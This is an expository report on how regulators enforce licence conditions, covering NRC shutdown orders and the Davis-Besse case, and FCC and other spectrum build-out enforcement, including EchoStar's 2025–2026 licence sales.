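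Inspectors find problems that companies miss. An NRC employee told CNN that some of these had been "significant safety findings" (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency*). The employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident but thought that inspectors would overlook more problems. Daily work seems to find more serious faults than some large team visits. King's review covered ten years of findings about how companies identify and correct problems. Of the 972 findings, 12 were serious enough to be rated white, and the team inspection held every two years had found none of those 12. The Commission nevertheless kept that inspection, but made it smaller and held it every three years.

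Both inspectors and plant operators miss some faults. In 2020, corrosion hidden under metal jacketing caused a leak in a backup cooling-water pipe at Diablo Canyon in California. The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, criticised the agency's oversight, but NRC staff replied that inspectors could not reasonably have found the corrosion beforehand. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, resident inspectors also missed severe corrosion of the reactor vessel's lid before workers discovered it in 2002.

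The inspector general's audits have criticised unclear procedures more often than they have identified missed dangers. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Processes* (2023) found that the rules for deciding when to send a special team after an event were unclear, and that the NRC had never assessed whether its guidance worked. The office's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (June 2026) called the programme "fundamentally robust" but again criticised the guidance.

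Inconsistency between inspectors is an older problem. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), the economist Jonathan Feinstein estimated how many violations inspectors missed and found that detection rates varied considerably between them. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined large differences between NRC regions in the number of low-level findings. The NRC retrained its inspectors in 2015 and the differences narrowed, but King warned that the effect fades as trained staff leave.

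### What the system depends on

The bearing example works because engineers broadly agree that core damage is the outcome to avoid and can trace the sequences of failures that lead to it. They also have decades of records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Without those records, there would be little reason to trust the number the model produces.

The system also needs inspectors who know which few things to check. According to the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025), inspectors examine small "smart" samples, choosing the items that matter most for risk rather than selecting at random. A clean sample therefore does not give a statistical estimate of faults elsewhere in the plant, and its value depends on how well the inspector chose. The Commission has ordered more training for resident inspectors as they take on specialist work. In September 2026, GAO called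 on the NRC in *Nuclear Power* to better assess how many staff it needs and with what skills.

New kinds of reactor will have much less operating history. King's commitment to at least two resident inspectors per site covers only today's large water-cooled plants, and the NRC is still deciding whether the new designs need any.

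## What happens when a regulator orders a reactor to shut down?

The licence requires the licensee to shut down the reactor if it misses a repair deadline, so the regulator often does not need to order a shutdown. An order matters when the licensee wants to keep the reactor running, or when the licence's limits do not cover the danger.

### The American procedure

The NRC issues shutdown orders under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, which covers any order to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The NRC must state either the violations it alleges or the "potentially hazardous conditions or other facts" that justify the action, so it can shut down a plant that has broken no rule.

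The licensee normally has 20 days to answer in writing and under oath. It must admit or deny each allegation, and it can demand a hearing.

A hearing can take months, so the NRC can make an order effective immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was wilful. It must give its reasons. In the NRC's staff template, *Order Modifying License (Effective Immediately)*, the signing official declares a lack of "reasonable assurance" that the plant can meet its requirements and that the public will be safe. As with the security orders of 2002, asking for a hearing does not suspend the order.

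The licensee can separately challenge the order's immediate effect by submitting evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff then have to persuade the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, that they have "adequate evidence", which is less than proof that the plant is dangerous. The presiding officer cannot suspend the order in the meantime, so the reactor stays shut. Even if the officer sides with the licensee, the order remains in force until the Commission itself has reviewed the matter.

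A licensee can also consent to an order, as Entergy did over the sirens at Indian Point. By consenting, it gives up its rights to a hearing and to court review, and the order has the same force as one issued after a hearing. If the order requires changes to the plant, consent also means that the NRC does not have to follow the backfit rule. Section 2.202 does not provide compensation for a licensee whose reactor is idle.

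### The British condition

In Britain, the licence gives the regulator, ONR, the power to order a shutdown. Under Condition 31, in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), a licensee that ONR directs to shut down a plant, operation or process must do so within the period ONR sets, and may not start it up again without ONR's consent.

The condition lists no grounds and provides for no sworn answer or hearing, although a licensee could seek judicial review of the direction. For restarts after periodic shutdowns under Condition 30, ONR's *LC30* requires the licensee to satisfy both itself and ONR that the plant can run safely until the next periodic shutdown before ONR gives consent. In the United States, the NRC writes the restart terms into each order.

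### A calculation error in March 1979

On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors in the eastern United States to shut down because of a mistake in a computer program. They were Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and the two Surry reactors in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the program to check whether safety-related pipes could survive an earthquake.

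An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and up and down at the same time, and the program added the two loads with their plus and minus signs. If the sideways shaking put a load of 10 on a pipe support and the vertical shaking put a load of −8 on it, the program would give a total of 2. One accepted method, which takes the square root of the sum of the squares, gives about 13. A support that looked strong enough in the program's calculations might therefore have failed in an earthquake.

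According to the NRC's orders for Surry, the agency issued them five days after Beaver Valley's owner explained the problem at a meeting on 8 March. NRC staff spent 10 to 12 March at Stone & Webster's offices going through the designs. Surry 1 had 48 hours to reach cold shutdown. Surry 2 was already down for repairs, so its order only kept it shut. Beaver Valley had stopped on 9 March without an order.

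Before restarting the Surry reactors, their owner had to recalculate the loads on every affected safety system with a correct program, then strengthen anything that fell short of the engineering code. The work kept most of the five plants out of service for months. Devanney estimates the lost capacity at about 4 gigawatts in *without regard to economic and social*, a critical account of the episode.

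In June 1979 the NRC's chairman defended the decision to shut these plants down by saying the agency was not assured that they could shut down safely in an earthquake, according to the NRC's letter to Representative John Dingell. No earthquake had struck and no pipe had broken. The owners had not ignored an explicit instruction either. The NRC later told Congress that it had no specific guidance on how to combine earthquake loads when it first reviewed the plants.

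In 1983, the NRC again used this power against a group of reactors. It gave five more plants 30 days to shut down and inspect their cooling pipes for cracks, after its experts reported dangerous cracking in at least 11 others, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after discovering that control room staff were sleeping on duty. One of the plant's two reactors stayed shut for about two years and the other for longer.

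The owner, Philadelphia Electric, had to convince the NRC that its operators would stay alert and that its managers would notice if they did not. This was much harder to demonstrate than the strength of a pipe support, and a new calculation could not settle it. The company changed its management and retrained its operators before the NRC let the plant restart.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) counts only one enforcement order to shut down an operating power plant in the NRC's first 28 years, the order against Peach Bottom. That count evidently leaves out the orders of 1979 and 1983, which dealt with faults in design and materials. Shutdown orders are rare even with those included.

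### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and the long road to restart

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's northern coast, has seven reactors and is the largest nuclear plant in the world. It belongs to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also ran Fukushima Daiichi. No reactor at the plant was operating in early 2021, but TEPCO was preparing to restart two. A series of security failures then came to light, including faulty intrusion detectors and the unauthorised use of a plant worker's identity card, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority OK's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear power plant restart* (2023).

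In April 2021 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant or loading it into the reactors. The plant was already idle, and its reactors could not restart without fresh fuel, so the order kept it shut down. The Independent's *TEPCO's operational ban is lifted* calls the ban unprecedented. The NRA lifted it on 27 December 2023, after inspections and meetings with the company.

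TEPCO still could not restart the plant, because Japanese operators customarily wait for local consent as well. It loaded fuel into unit 6 in June 2025. The governor of Niigata Prefecture agreed in November and the prefectural assembly backed the decision in December, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026). Unit 6 started up in January 2026, after about 14 years out of use. The security order covered less than a fifth of that time. Safety upgrades after Fukushima, the NRA's reviews and local politics took up most of the rest.

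### Davis-Besse: an order that the NRC did not issue

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant is on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie. Its reactor vessel had a steel lid about six inches thick, and 69 tubes, called nozzles, passed through the lid to carry the control rods. In early 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks that ran almost halfway around two of that plant's nozzles. If such a crack spread far enough, the pressure in the vessel could blow the nozzle out, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

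On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin asking the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why they could safely wait. The NRC can use a bulletin to require an answer, but not an inspection. Even so, the owners of all but two of these reactors sent plans to meet the deadline, according to GAO. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

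FirstEnergy relied partly on earlier inspections by remote camera, which had covered 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. Deposits of boric acid, which the company blamed on leaks elsewhere, hid the rest. Operators add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the chain reaction, but it can corrode ordinary steel when wet. By then, inspectors had found cracked, leaking nozzles at all six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer.

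By 21 November the NRC's staff had drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down by 31 December. Travers (2001), in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, told the commissioners that the staff intended to issue it with immediate effect. The draft cited a potentially hazardous condition and called it "highly probable" that the plant was already leaking in breach of its licence. FirstEnergy would have had to inspect every nozzle, and could not have restarted the reactor until NRC staff accepted the results. According to an accompanying memo, the NRC would not need the order if the company committed to shutting down and inspecting by the same date.

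At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February. It also offered to lower the reactor's temperature from 605°F to 598°F and have a named operator ready to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official later dismissed the measures as "window dressing", although other staff thought the operator would reduce the risk considerably. The NRC accepted the offer within days, and learned only afterwards that the operator would also have other duties.

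The original positions were 31 December and 31 March, and 16 February is within two days of the midpoint, which looks more like the result of bargaining than of a safety calculation. The December date had no precise scientific basis either. The NRC had chosen it to get information quickly while giving owners time to plan.

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. In March workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid and found three cracked nozzles, roughly what NRC staff had predicted. They also found a cavity the size of a pineapple, which nobody at the NRC had predicted. Acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. The lining was not designed to bear the pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. The NRC later estimated, with a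 good deal of uncertainty, that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy had to establish the cause of the corrosion, fit a new lid and correct the programmes that should have caught the damage. It also replaced the plant's management. An NRC panel worked through a checklist and held public meetings near the plant. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, but issued a further order and continued its extra oversight, according to its *EA-03-214*. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $640 million.

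### The dispute over Davis-Besse

In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the delay was largely meant to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that the NRC seemed to have informally adopted a rule requiring "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would close a plant. The official responsible for reactor regulation told investigators that he never meant to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis for it.

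The Commission rejected most of this. Its chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the draft order had always been a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to justify a later date. He said that the relevant experts had all agreed that seven more weeks posed no significant safety concern. He added that the cracks turned out to be of the size and type they had expected, and that it was unfair to judge the decision by corrosion nobody knew about. The Commission also denied requiring absolute proof, and said that no senior staff member remembered the official expressing such doubts. It conceded that the staff should have recorded their reasons earlier.

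The NRC's own risk estimate only weakly supported the decision. Its staff had put the yearly chance of a nozzle failure at about 1 in 50, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at about 1 in 370, which together make the yearly chance of core damage roughly 1 in 18,500. Under the guidance the NRC was using, it would generally refuse a licence change that added more than 1 in 100,000 to that yearly chance. Officials answered that the plant would run for only seven weeks and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low, because it left out corrosion, and too uncertain to be of much use.

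GAO could not judge whether the delay had been reasonable, because the NRC had kept so few records of how it decided. GAO found nothing in the files to confirm or refute the charge about money. It did agree that the NRC had put itself in a "Catch-22". The agency believed it needed firm proof of a leak before it could order a shutdown for breach of the licence, but inspectors could get that proof only by shutting the reactor down.

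The NRC had the legal power to order the shutdown, so the dispute is about why it settled. Section 2.202 allows an order on the basis of potentially hazardous conditions, and the staff had drafted the order on that basis. The evidence from six sister reactors was surely more than "mere suspicion". Meserve's point about hindsight is fair with regard to the cavity, but the NRC had known for years that boric acid could corrode a reactor's steel, and the deposits on the lid kept FirstEnergy from seeing its nozzles.

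The bargain also depended on what FirstEnergy told the NRC. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency about the earlier inspections. The same year the NRC barred David Geisen, a former Davis-Besse employee, from the nuclear industry for five years. Geisen's case led to the current rules on who must prove what when someone challenges an order that takes effect immediately, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015).

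### Biblis: an unlawful order

Germany acted too hastily in 2011. Within days of the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced that eight older reactors would close for three months. German states supervise nuclear plants, so the state ministries had to give the orders. On 18 March, Hesse's environment ministry responded to the disaster in Japan by ordering the utility RWE to close Biblis A and B immediately, although it had found no new fault there. The authorities did not consult the owners or seek independent advice on the plants' safety, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*.

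RWE complied and challenged the order in court in April. In early 2013 the higher administrative court in Hesse found the order unlawful because the ministry had not heard RWE before issuing it and had exceeded its discretion, Power Magazine reported. Hesse appealed, and in January 2014 the Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand.

By the time RWE won, it could gain only money, because Parliament had passed a law in the summer of 2011 that ended the reactors' right to operate. The company claimed €235 million in damages, and in 2016 people familiar with the case thought it had a fair chance of a settlement, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*.

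Other utilities that obeyed the same kind of order did worse. In 2016, a court in Bonn rejected EnBW's claim for €261 million. In German law, a company must normally contest an unlawful official act before it can claim damages for it, as Energy Transition's *EnBW* (2016) explains. In April 2011, EnBW had publicly doubted that the order was legal but announced that it would not sue. The court also held that EnBW could not claim from the federal government, because the state government had issued the order.

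The utilities made a separate claim over the law that permanently closed their plants. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law but found that the companies were entitled to "reasonable" compensation, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim*. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion.

An American licensee in RWE's position would also have received its hearing only after the shutdown, but section 2.202 expressly allows this if the NRC states why the order cannot wait and has adequate evidence. Hesse's ministry, by contrast, could not convince the courts that it had been right to skip the hearing.

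### Does the rarity of orders show strength or reluctance?

Regulators seldom issue formal shutdown orders, and licensees often stop before they have to. On an optimistic view, this is how a strong power should work. A licensee that expects to lose can stop voluntarily to choose a convenient date and avoid a public finding against it, and the regulator avoids a hearing. Beaver Valley shut down four days before the NRC ordered it to in 1979, and in 2001 most owners of vulnerable reactors agreed to inspect them when the NRC asked them to in a bulletin. They might have been less willing if the NRC had been unable to follow the bulletin with an order.

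Critics say the NRC avoids confrontation. The Davis-Besse case supports them. The licensee refused to shut down by the NRC's date, and the staff had written the order, but the NRC still let the reactor run for half of the disputed time. The Union of Concerned Scientists remarked that if the NRC needed irrefutable proof of every suspected problem, it would probably never issue a shutdown order.

Counting orders cannot settle the argument, since a low number is consistent with both accounts. Cases where a licensee resists are more informative, but they support different conclusions. In 1979 the NRC acted within a week, when engineers had found a definite error and the remedy was a new calculation. It hesitated over Davis-Besse in 2001, when the evidence came from other plants and the licensee was offering reassurance about its own. The threat of an order still brought the Davis-Besse shutdown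 forward by six weeks, though not to the date NRC staff had said safety required.

An idle reactor earns nothing while its owner goes on paying for staff and repairs, so the owner has reason to fight for even a short postponement of a shutdown. The regulator does not bear that loss, but it knows that it will have to defend imposing it, as the NRC had to before Congress in 1979. Once the reactor is shut, the licensee needs the regulator's agreement to restart it and has every reason to produce the missing evidence quickly. FirstEnergy argued through the autumn of 2001 that it did not need to inspect its nozzles, then spent the next two years proving that it had repaired everything on the NRC's list.

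This makes the standard for the initial decision especially important. GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including how to weigh risk estimates against other evidence. The NRC refused, saying its existing guidance was sufficient.

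## How are build-out and public-interest obligations in spectrum licences enforced?

Nuclear licence conditions mostly limit what an operator may do, but a spectrum licence also requires its holder to act, for example by covering a set share of the population by a set date or, for a broadcaster, by serving the local audience. Two transmitters on the same channel in the same area interfere with each other, so a company that leaves its channel idle keeps everyone else off it. A company may do this to resell the licence when prices rise or to keep the spectrum away from a competitor.

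Auctions do not ensure that spectrum is used, since the highest bidder may still find waiting more profitable than building. When Congress let the FCC auction licences in 1993, it told the agency to set deadlines and penalties to prevent "stockpiling or warehousing of spectrum". Such rules usually take the form of a build-out obligation, which requires the licensee to build a network covering a set share of people or territory by a set date.

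### The FCC's penalties

The FCC can respond to a breach in six main ways, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe:

| Tool | Legal basis | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Communications Act, section 503 | The licensee can answer the charge first. If it refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue for the money |
| Shorter term | Section 309(k), for broadcasters | The FCC renews the licence for less than the usual eight years |
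| Modification | Section 316 | The FCC changes the licence in the public interest, after giving the holder at least 30 days to protest |
| Non-renewal | Section 309(k), for broadcasters | The FCC refuses a new term, after offering a hearing |
| Automatic termination | FCC rules, sections 1.946 and 1.955 | The licence ends on the day the holder misses its final construction or coverage deadline |
| Revocation | Section 312 | The FCC ends the licence early, after offering a hearing at which it must prove its case |

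A company can lose its licence through revocation or automatic termination. For revocation, the FCC has to make the case. With automatic termination, the rules set the penalty in advance, and the licensee has to show that it built what it promised. It can ask for more time if something beyond its control caused the delay, but the rules exclude some reasons, including a failure to raise money or order equipment in time, and a plan to sell the licence.

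A build-out deadline resembles the 72-hour repair limit for a nuclear plant's diesel generator, but a coverage claim is harder to check because it rests on maps and signal models that FCC staff must assess. The FCC can also waive its rules if it finds that doing so would serve the public interest.

### DISH's promise to build a fourth network

In 2019 T-Mobile was buying Sprint, which would reduce the number of national mobile networks in the United States from four to three. The Justice Department insisted on a replacement for Sprint, according to Fierce Network's *FCC ends investigation into EchoStar's 5G build, spectrum use*. DISH, a satellite television company that held a lot of spectrum but ran no mobile network, agreed to buy Sprint's Boost Mobile brand and build a 5G network.

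DISH also needed more time on several licences whose construction deadlines were approaching. Blum (2019), in *Testimony of Jeff Blum*, told Californian regulators what the company had promised the FCC in exchange:

- It would offer 5G to 20% of the US population by June 2022 and 70% by June 2023.
- In its main bands, it would cover 70% or 75% of the people in every licence area by June 2023. If it had reached half the national population by then, it would have until June 2025.
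- In the 600 MHz band, whose signals travel far and pass through walls well, it would cover 75% of the people in every area by June 2025, four years earlier than the ordinary rules required.
- It would pay up to $2.2 billion if it missed certain commitments.

In September 2020, the FCC wrote DISH's promises into its licences. If DISH missed a final deadline in one area, it would automatically lose its licence there but keep the others. DISH also agreed not to sell its 600 MHz licences for six years without the FCC's approval.

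Three years later DISH was on schedule. The FCC's *DISH's Buildout Submission and Proposed Testing Methodology* (2023) confirmed that DISH had reached 70% of the population and built at least 15,000 sites, which qualified it for the extension to June 2025. One commitment was still open because DISH had yet to prove by drive tests (measurements taken from vehicles on the road) that 70% of the population could get average download speeds of 35 megabits per second.

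The local targets were harder because they required DISH to build in thinly populated areas as well as cities. On 17 September 2024 EchoStar, which by then owned DISH, asked for another extension. The FCC's staff granted it within three days, according to the Benton Institute's *Wireless EchoStar gets more time to meet 5G buildout requirements*. The deadline for most of the bands became December 2026, with a further extension to June 2028. Inside Towers' *FCC OKs Extending DISH 5G Network Build Deadlines* reports that EchoStar promised in exchange to cover 80% of the population by the end of 2024, have 24,000 towers by June 2025 and offer a cheap 5G plan.

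VTel, a small Vermont carrier that had bid against DISH at auction, asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that the staff had no authority to extend a deadline the commissioners had set.

### The inquiry of May 2025

Brendan Carr, who had criticised the extension as a commissioner, became FCC chairman in January 2025. On 9 May he wrote to EchoStar's chairman, Charlie Ergen, that the agency was reviewing the company's compliance. He accused EchoStar of "negotiating behind closed doors" with the previous administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Reviews EchoStar's 2 GHz Spectrum Rights* (2025). If the FCC had withdrawn the extension, the June 2025 deadlines would have applied again, leaving EchoStar about a month to meet them, and it could have lost its licences wherever it fell short.

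EchoStar responded to the FCC's inquiry into its 5G build-out by saying that it had met or exceeded every commitment. The inquiry also covered EchoStar's use of a band that SpaceX wanted for satellites. Communications Daily's *SpaceX Seen as Benefactor in FCC Probe of EchoStar's 5G Buildout* reports that SpaceX had been telling the FCC that EchoStar barely used the band, and that the analyst Walt Piecyk thought the inquiry "clearly" originated with SpaceX.

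On 30 May EchoStar chose not to make an interest payment of about $326 million, which put it in default with 30 days to pay. It withheld another $183 million on 2 June. At the end of June it said it would make both payments but skip a third, of $114 million. In Spiwak, *The Curious Case of Brendan Carr Versus EchoStar*, a telecoms lawyer warned that the threat to the licences would frighten lenders, and that without loans EchoStar could not build the network it needed to keep the licences. But the company was already losing money, and withholding payments may have given it some bargaining power. President Trump reportedly met Carr and Ergen in June and urged them to reach a deal that would avoid a large bankruptcy.

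EchoStar announced on 26 August that it would sell its 600 MHz and 3.45 GHz licences to AT&T for about $23 billion. On 8 September it announced the sale of other licences to SpaceX for about $17 billion, half in cash and half in SpaceX stock. Carr, the FCC's chairman, ended the inquiry the same day. He told his staff to dismiss VTel's challenge and to find that EchoStar's build-out obligations "have been satisfied", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Ends EchoStar Probes* (2025). He had questioned EchoStar's compliance four months earlier, before it agreed to sell the spectrum and begin taking down its cell sites.

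### What the FCC has approved since

On 12 May 2026 the FCC's staff approved both sales. They dismissed VTel's petition the same day because VTel could not show that the extension had directly harmed it. The FCC's *Monitoring DISH's Compliance with Conditions Granting an Extension of Time* (2026) therefore did not decide whether staff may extend a deadline that the commissioners set.

T-Mobile and an association of rural carriers asked the FCC to take back licences that EchoStar had not built out. In *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026), the FCC refused to do so for the 600 MHz licences. Most of these had reached their build-out deadline on 14 June 2025, and EchoStar had filed construction notices for some and extension requests for the rest. The FCC left those filings undecided for eleven months, then declared them moot because it was giving AT&T new deadlines.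 It therefore never decided whether EchoStar's 600 MHz licences should have terminated.

The final date for local coverage has moved a long way:

| Decision | Main band sold to SpaceX (AWS-4) | 600 MHz band sold to AT&T |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of 2020 | June 2023, or June 2025 if DISH covered half the country | June 2025 |
| Extension of 2024 | December 2026, then June 2028 | June 2028 for some licences |
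| Sales of 2026 | November 2036 | July 2036 |

AT&T had offered to cover only 40% of the people in each licence area. The FCC required it to cover 40% within five years and 75% within ten, and also set national targets of 40% after three years and 75% after five. If AT&T misses an early target, the deadline for a later one comes a year or two sooner. If it misses the final target in an area, it automatically loses that licence and can never regain it.

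SpaceX will serve phones directly from satellites, so the FCC replaced the duty to build a ground network with targets for signal strength and data speed. By November 2036, service must be available outdoors 90% of the time across 90% of each area, and SpaceX must supply measurements to prove it. The FCC's *Applications of Spectrum Business Trust 2025-1, Space Exploration Technologies Corp., and EchoStar* (2026) provides for automatic termination if SpaceX has "failed to meet all" of the final requirements, which could mean missing any one of them or missing every one.

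The FCC also made EchoStar put $2.4 billion into a fund for claims by the companies that had built its network. Fierce Network's *FCC gives conditional OK to EchoStar's spectrum sales to AT&T, SpaceX* reports that DISH's wireless subsidiary had stopped paying many of them, arguing that the FCC had forced the sale and so excused it from its contracts. The subsidiary filed for bankruptcy on 30 June 2026, and its filings raised the possibility that an $8.8 billion loan from another part of the group could be claimed against the fund. The FCC's follow-up order of 30 July, *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* (2026), excluded such claims and cited the group's own figure of more than $13 billion spent on the network.

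AT&T completed its purchase in July. The SpaceX transfer should finish by November 2027, and in October the FCC approved 15,000 satellites for SpaceX's phone service (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX Request for 15,000 Direct-to-Device Satellites*).

### What the threat achieved

The threat of losing its licences helped push EchoStar to sell spectrum it was using lightly or not at all. By November 2025, AT&T was using EchoStar's 3.45 GHz spectrum under a lease, before the FCC had approved the sale. Formally reclaiming the licences would probably have taken years of litigation. The FCC also could not hold a new auction when the inquiry began, because Congress had let its auction authority lapse in 2023 and restored it only in July 2025. Jeffrey Westling of the American Action Forum, a think tank, thought a forced sale "isn't the worst outcome", according to Communications Daily's *EchoStar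 Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals*.

But it was an odd penalty, because EchoStar had paid just over $4.4 billion for the spectrum it sold to SpaceX for $17 billion, according to Frank Rayal, another analyst quoted there. A company that leaves spectrum unused could conclude that the worst likely outcome is a profitable sale. The losses fell more heavily on tower owners and builders, who had no say in the dispute.

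Measured by the coverage targets, the fourth national network did exist for a while. DISH reached 70% of the population on time, and EchoStar certified in 2025 that it had met its later commitments, including 80% coverage. But the targets counted the people who could get a signal, and Carr pointed out that Boost had fewer subscribers than when DISH bought it. Boost still sells mobile service, mainly over AT&T's network. A federal judge has since released DISH from its separate promise to the Justice Department to build and run a national network, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*. The duty was measurable and DISH met much of it, but the Justice Department did not get the lasting competitor it wanted.

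### NextWave: a cancelled licence that came back

Bankruptcy law can block the automatic cancellation of a licence. In 1996 a new company, NextWave, won 63 mobile licences at auction with bids of about $4.7 billion, which the FCC let it pay in instalments. Spectrum prices then fell, NextWave could not raise the money, and in 1998 it filed for bankruptcy. The FCC declared that the licences had been cancelled automatically when NextWave missed a payment, and in 2001 it re-auctioned the spectrum for about $16 billion.

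In *FCC v. NextWave* (2003) the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against the FCC. The Bankruptcy Code forbids a government body to revoke a bankrupt company's licence solely because the company has not paid a debt that the bankruptcy court could discharge. The FCC argued that it had a regulatory purpose, since prompt payment showed that a company was fit to hold spectrum. The Court held that the FCC's motive was irrelevant and that automatic cancellation counted as revocation.

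The winners of the second auction never received the NextWave licences they had bid for. NextWave returned some spectrum in a settlement and in 2004 agreed to sell the rest to Verizon Wireless for about $3 billion. The ruling concerns debts, so it should not protect a bankrupt company that fails to build its network. But it gives regulators a reason to collect full payment before issuing a licence, as the FCC now generally does, and to keep payment terms separate from coverage duties.

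### India's 122 cancellations

India cancelled licences on a much larger scale. In January 2008 its telecoms ministry issued 122 regional mobile licences at prices set in 2001. The ministry claimed to serve applicants in order of arrival, but it brought the cut-off date forward after applications had come in and changed the procedure in ways that favoured some companies. On 2 February 2012 the Supreme Court of India found the process arbitrary and unconstitutional and quashed all 122 licences. It let the operators continue for four months, later extended, while the government prepared an auction.

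The fault lay mainly in how the state had granted the licences. Some holders had also failed to meet their roll-out obligations, and in 2010 the Indian regulator recommended cancelling dozens of licences for that reason, but the government did not act. The Court's ruling affected companies that had built networks as well as those that had built almost nothing.

Etisalat of the United Arab Emirates wrote off about $827 million and left India. Norway's Telenor, which had tens of millions of Indian customers, bought back spectrum in six regions at the November 2012 auction, then sold its Indian business to a competitor a few years later. The auction raised about a third of what the government had expected and drew no bids for Delhi or Mumbai. Foreign direct investment in Indian telecoms fell from about $2 billion in the year to March 2012 to about $300 million the next year. The cancellations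 were probably one cause, but India had also alarmed foreign investors in 2012 with a retrospective tax aimed at deals like Vodafone's.

In 2017 a trial court acquitted the former telecoms minister and the other defendants of corruption, but this did not restore the licences.

### Britain's rural coverage duties

British regulators have used smaller penalties. Under the Shared Rural Network, agreed in March 2020, the four mobile operators committed about £530 million and the government about £500 million to improve rural 4G coverage. Ofcom, the communications regulator, required each operator in its licence to cover 88% of the UK's land area by June 2024 and 90% by January 2027. Because the targets are for land area, an operator cannot meet them by adding masts in towns. Ofcom can fine an operator up to 10% of its relevant revenue for a breach.

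Before the first deadline, three of the four operators warned that they were behind schedule and asked for more time, but the government refused. By the end of 2024, at least one operator's signal reached 95% of the country, a year ahead of the programme's overall target. Public money paid for part of this coverage, so it cannot all be attributed to the licence duty.

Ofcom had earlier threatened to shorten O2's licence for missing a coverage target. The licence required O2 to offer 3G to 80% of the population by the end of 2007, but Ofcom found that it had reached about 76%. Ofcom gave O2 until the middle of 2008 to meet the target, or it would cut four months from the end of the licence, a loss it put at about £40 million. O2 reached the target. The penalty would have been large enough to matter to O2, and Ofcom could have imposed it without cutting off any customers.

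### WLBT and the broadcaster's public-interest duty

Broadcasters have a much vaguer duty, to serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The best-known attempt to enforce it concerned WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, where more than 40% of the audience was Black. Viewers complained that the station promoted segregation, kept Black people off the air and interrupted network coverage of civil rights with false notices of technical trouble.

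In 1964 the United Church of Christ had volunteers monitor the station for a week and asked the FCC not to renew its licence. The FCC said that only companies with an economic or technical interest had a right to take part in the case, which excluded members of the public. It acknowledged grounds for concern but renewed the licence for one year, as a kind of probation.

A federal appeals court overturned this in 1966 and held that responsible representatives of the audience could challenge a renewal. The FCC then held a hearing, put the burden of proof on the viewers and in 1968 renewed WLBT's licence for a full three-year term. In 1969 the court threw out that decision too. It called the FCC's handling of the case "beyond repair" and ordered the agency to invite new applicants for the licence. A non-profit group took over the station in 1971, seven years after the complaint.

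The FCC has seldom refused a renewal since, and hardly ever for poor service to the audience. One exception came in 1975, when it refused to renew Alabama's educational television licences because the stations had neglected Black viewers, though it let the state apply again. In 1980 the FCC found RKO General unfit to keep three large television stations, but the appeals court upheld only the loss of the Boston licence, because RKO had been dishonest with the FCC. Since 1996 the law has required the FCC to renew a station's licence if the station has served the public interest and committed no serious violations, without considering whether a competitor would do better.

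The FCC has had more success where it has set a numerical standard for part of the duty. Since 1996 it has expected television stations to show about three hours a week of educational programmes for children. Univision, a Spanish-language network, counted soap operas towards the total, and in 2007 it agreed to pay a $24 million settlement.

### Which duties a regulator can enforce

A duty is easiest to enforce when it has a numerical target, a deadline and a consequence fixed in advance. O2 could not dispute that 76% fell short of its 80% target, whereas WLBT's owners could argue for years about what the public interest required. A vague duty also lets the regulator decide what counts as a breach, so it can leave the duty unenforced for decades or use it to pressure a broadcaster it dislikes.

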